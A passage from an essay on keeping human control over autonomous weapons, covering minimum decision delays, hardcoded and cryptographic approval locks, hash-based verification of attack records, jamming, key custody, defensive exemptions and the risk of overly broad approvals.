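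A minimum delay would at least prevent instant approvals. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the attack. Commanders could waive the requirement, and some defensive weapons would be exempt. She relies partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds couldn't form even a minimal picture of what was happening, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. Other research found that soldiers were noticeably worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by around ten seconds.

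A five-second minimum adds little delay, and a timer is easy to build into a lock. But an officer may have to find out whether a photograph is out of date, which takes longer than a driver needs to notice the road in front of him. Even the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each Lavender target would seldom be enough. ARI also cites the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, and puts their decision time at less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put it at about a minute, and the crew still made the mistake. Viteznik presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders can add to, which is probably the strongest claim one can make for it.

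Other writers want the limit built into the machine. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week the Pentagon's deadline for a new directive expired, argued that "hardcoding" human control would do more good than defining killer robots. The word is ambiguous, because to programmers it usually means writing a rule into software so that users can't change it. Such a rule is stronger than a menu setting but weaker than a separate device, since a software update can remove it. The chip that Blycha and colleagues describe is closer to a hard interlock. Their design can also require several named officers to approve certain attacks, each through a separately run system that contributes part of the credential, so that one compromised system can't release the weapon.

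### Records that an enemy could check

An interlock protects against a military's own mistakes but gives other countries little reassurance, because a drone that waits for a human command may look identical from the outside to one that doesn't. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who works on arms control, explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that inspecting the software would not solve this problem, because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and could load a different program as soon as the inspectors left.

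He proposes checking attacks afterward, with a method he and Mark Gubrud first put forward in 2013. The method assumes a treaty that requires a responsible person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired.
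2. Software reduces each record to a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The country keeps the full records secret and gives the hashes to a treaty organization.
4. Months later, the organization asks for some of the full records, chosen at random or because an attack looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again, and any difference shows that someone has changed the record.

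The weapon also stores the control station's hash right after an attack, which proves that the two were in contact. A weapon that destroys itself can't do this, so it would send its information to the control station beforehand. That variant would matter a lot for cheap attack drones. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. He also says the method needs testing and that researchers should study how a country might cheat.

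For the midnight order, the records would show the command, an explosion at 3:07 and no human action in between. An inspector could fairly conclude that nobody had controlled the attack, though a government might reply that the commander had controlled it in advance. The scheme is better at showing that a person acted than that the person thought about it, because a video of an officer's hands would look much the same whether or not he had studied the target.

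### Jamming, keys and incoming missiles

Jamming is the most common practical reason soldiers have to distrust locks. A scope lock partly avoids the problem because the drone carries the signed statement and needs no radio signal to check it, but a cancellation may not arrive. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, a drone out of contact follows its last instructions until they expire, and a cancellation takes effect only when the link returns. A short expiry limits the damage that an obsolete approval can do, but more drones return without attacking.

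An enemy can interfere with a drone's navigation and cameras as well as its radio. If a drone lost permission to attack whenever its position became uncertain, an enemy could create a safe area by jamming constantly. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli still rejects leaving the permission unchanged, because this "converts uncertainty into permission". He would let a drone that has lost permission to attack keep navigating, follow its target or return to a set area. Some kinds of target could stay eligible if several independent sensors on the drone agreed.

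Oktenli's more original point is that permission should return only after good evidence has lasted for some time or an operator has confirmed it, a rule he states as "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". If a second or two of clean signals restored full permission, an enemy could gain some influence over when a drone could attack by switching a jammer on and off. A scope lock would need such a rule at the edge of its approved area, where an unstable position reading could put the drone inside and outside the line several times a minute.

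Keys raise the conflict between "always" and "never" that nuclear planners know well. If only a general has a key, a battalion may lose its target while it waits for approval. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) warns that holding the authority at the highest levels would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon. He would let a division or joint task force control autonomous weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and give brigades or even battalions authority over less controversial ones. But every additional key is another that someone can steal, lend or leave unsecured. Digital signatures help if the enemy captures a drone, because it contains only public keys, which can check an approval but can't create one. If the enemy captures an officer's card, however, drones that are out of contact will keep accepting it until their lists expire.

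Some defensive weapons must fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armored vehicles, destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds. ARI would exempt them, along with guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Deveraux also treats missile defense as a separate category. The exemption is reasonable when the target is certainly a projectile in flight. But an exemption for everything that a computer labels a missile would also have covered both Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003. Larger defensive systems could keep a switch like the one on Aegis warships, which doesn't slow individual shots.

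### Forty warheads and one approval

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, makes the best-known case against close supervision in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds its own target within seconds. It would take 40 operators to approve or stop every one. Work calls a blanket requirement for real-time supervision "neither realistic nor desirable", and warns that it could drive commanders back to unguided weapons, which might kill more civilians.

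Work's objection is convincing against a rule that a person must approve each shot, but a scope lock doesn't require that. One signature can authorize all 40 submunitions against a particular group of vehicles for the next ten minutes. Work wants weapons to stay within "authorized sets of legal, ethical, operational, spatial, and temporal bounds", and a lock could enforce the spatial and temporal ones.

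Approving whole groups also reduces the risk that the lock becomes routine. An officer who must sign 200 separate releases in a night will soon sign without reading, as the programmer did with his permission prompts. Blycha and colleagues concede that their system would record an unexamined approval but not prevent it, and that nobody has solved how to present so many decisions to a person so quickly. With ten signatures a night, an officer could spend half an hour on each. But each signature would cover about 20 strikes, so a careless one would do more harm.

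### When a broad approval empties the lock

A scope lock enforces whatever scope an officer signs. A signed statement that allowed 500 drones to attack any military vehicle in a province for a month would pass every check in the device. In the invented case, if the scope included all 40 bad requests, the lock would refuse none of them, so adding it to the conversational check would prevent no bad strikes.

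Older weapons help show when an approval becomes too broad. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, can cover about 15 acres with its submunitions when released from high altitude. After the 1991 Gulf War, the military developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon designed to search for missile launchers across 62 square miles, an area more than 2,600 times as large. It would attack only objects that matched a library of approved targets. CNAS reports that the tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded the weapon because they worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and length of the search. A data link to an operator might have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

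Area alone is a poor measure, though. CAPTOR, a mine the Navy introduced in 1979, could wait on the deep ocean floor for a submarine and then release a torpedo at it without human approval. CNAS considers its risk extremely low because there were no civilians at that depth, the mine did not target surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The risk depends on how much could be inside the scope that the approver doesn't know about, and how quickly that could change.

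The Pentagon's directive is of limited help because, as Just Security notes, it does not specify how narrowly an officer must define a group of targets. Work and Deveraux are less worried about broad definitions. Work considers the standard of human judgment met as long as the attack follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Deveraux would accept proper planning by a trained and certified staff.

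A person can exercise judgment before launch, as artillery crews have always had to, since nobody can call back a shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while the drones over the launchers may wait five hours. Deveraux's checklist partly addresses this by requiring planners to specify flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. He also suggests that policy could forbid autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. Many rocket launchers are trucks, so under that rule the midnight order might need a person to confirm each target.

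A staff can test a scope before anyone signs it by listing realistic requests that the lock would block. For the launchers, these might include a fourth vehicle, an aim point beside the village and a strike at six in the morning. If nobody can think of such a request, the scope is too broad for the lock to be a useful check. The staff can also lay the proposed circles over drone video from the previous few nights. If forty farm vehicles drove through them between midnight and dawn, the commander has good reason to shrink the circles or require the second signature.
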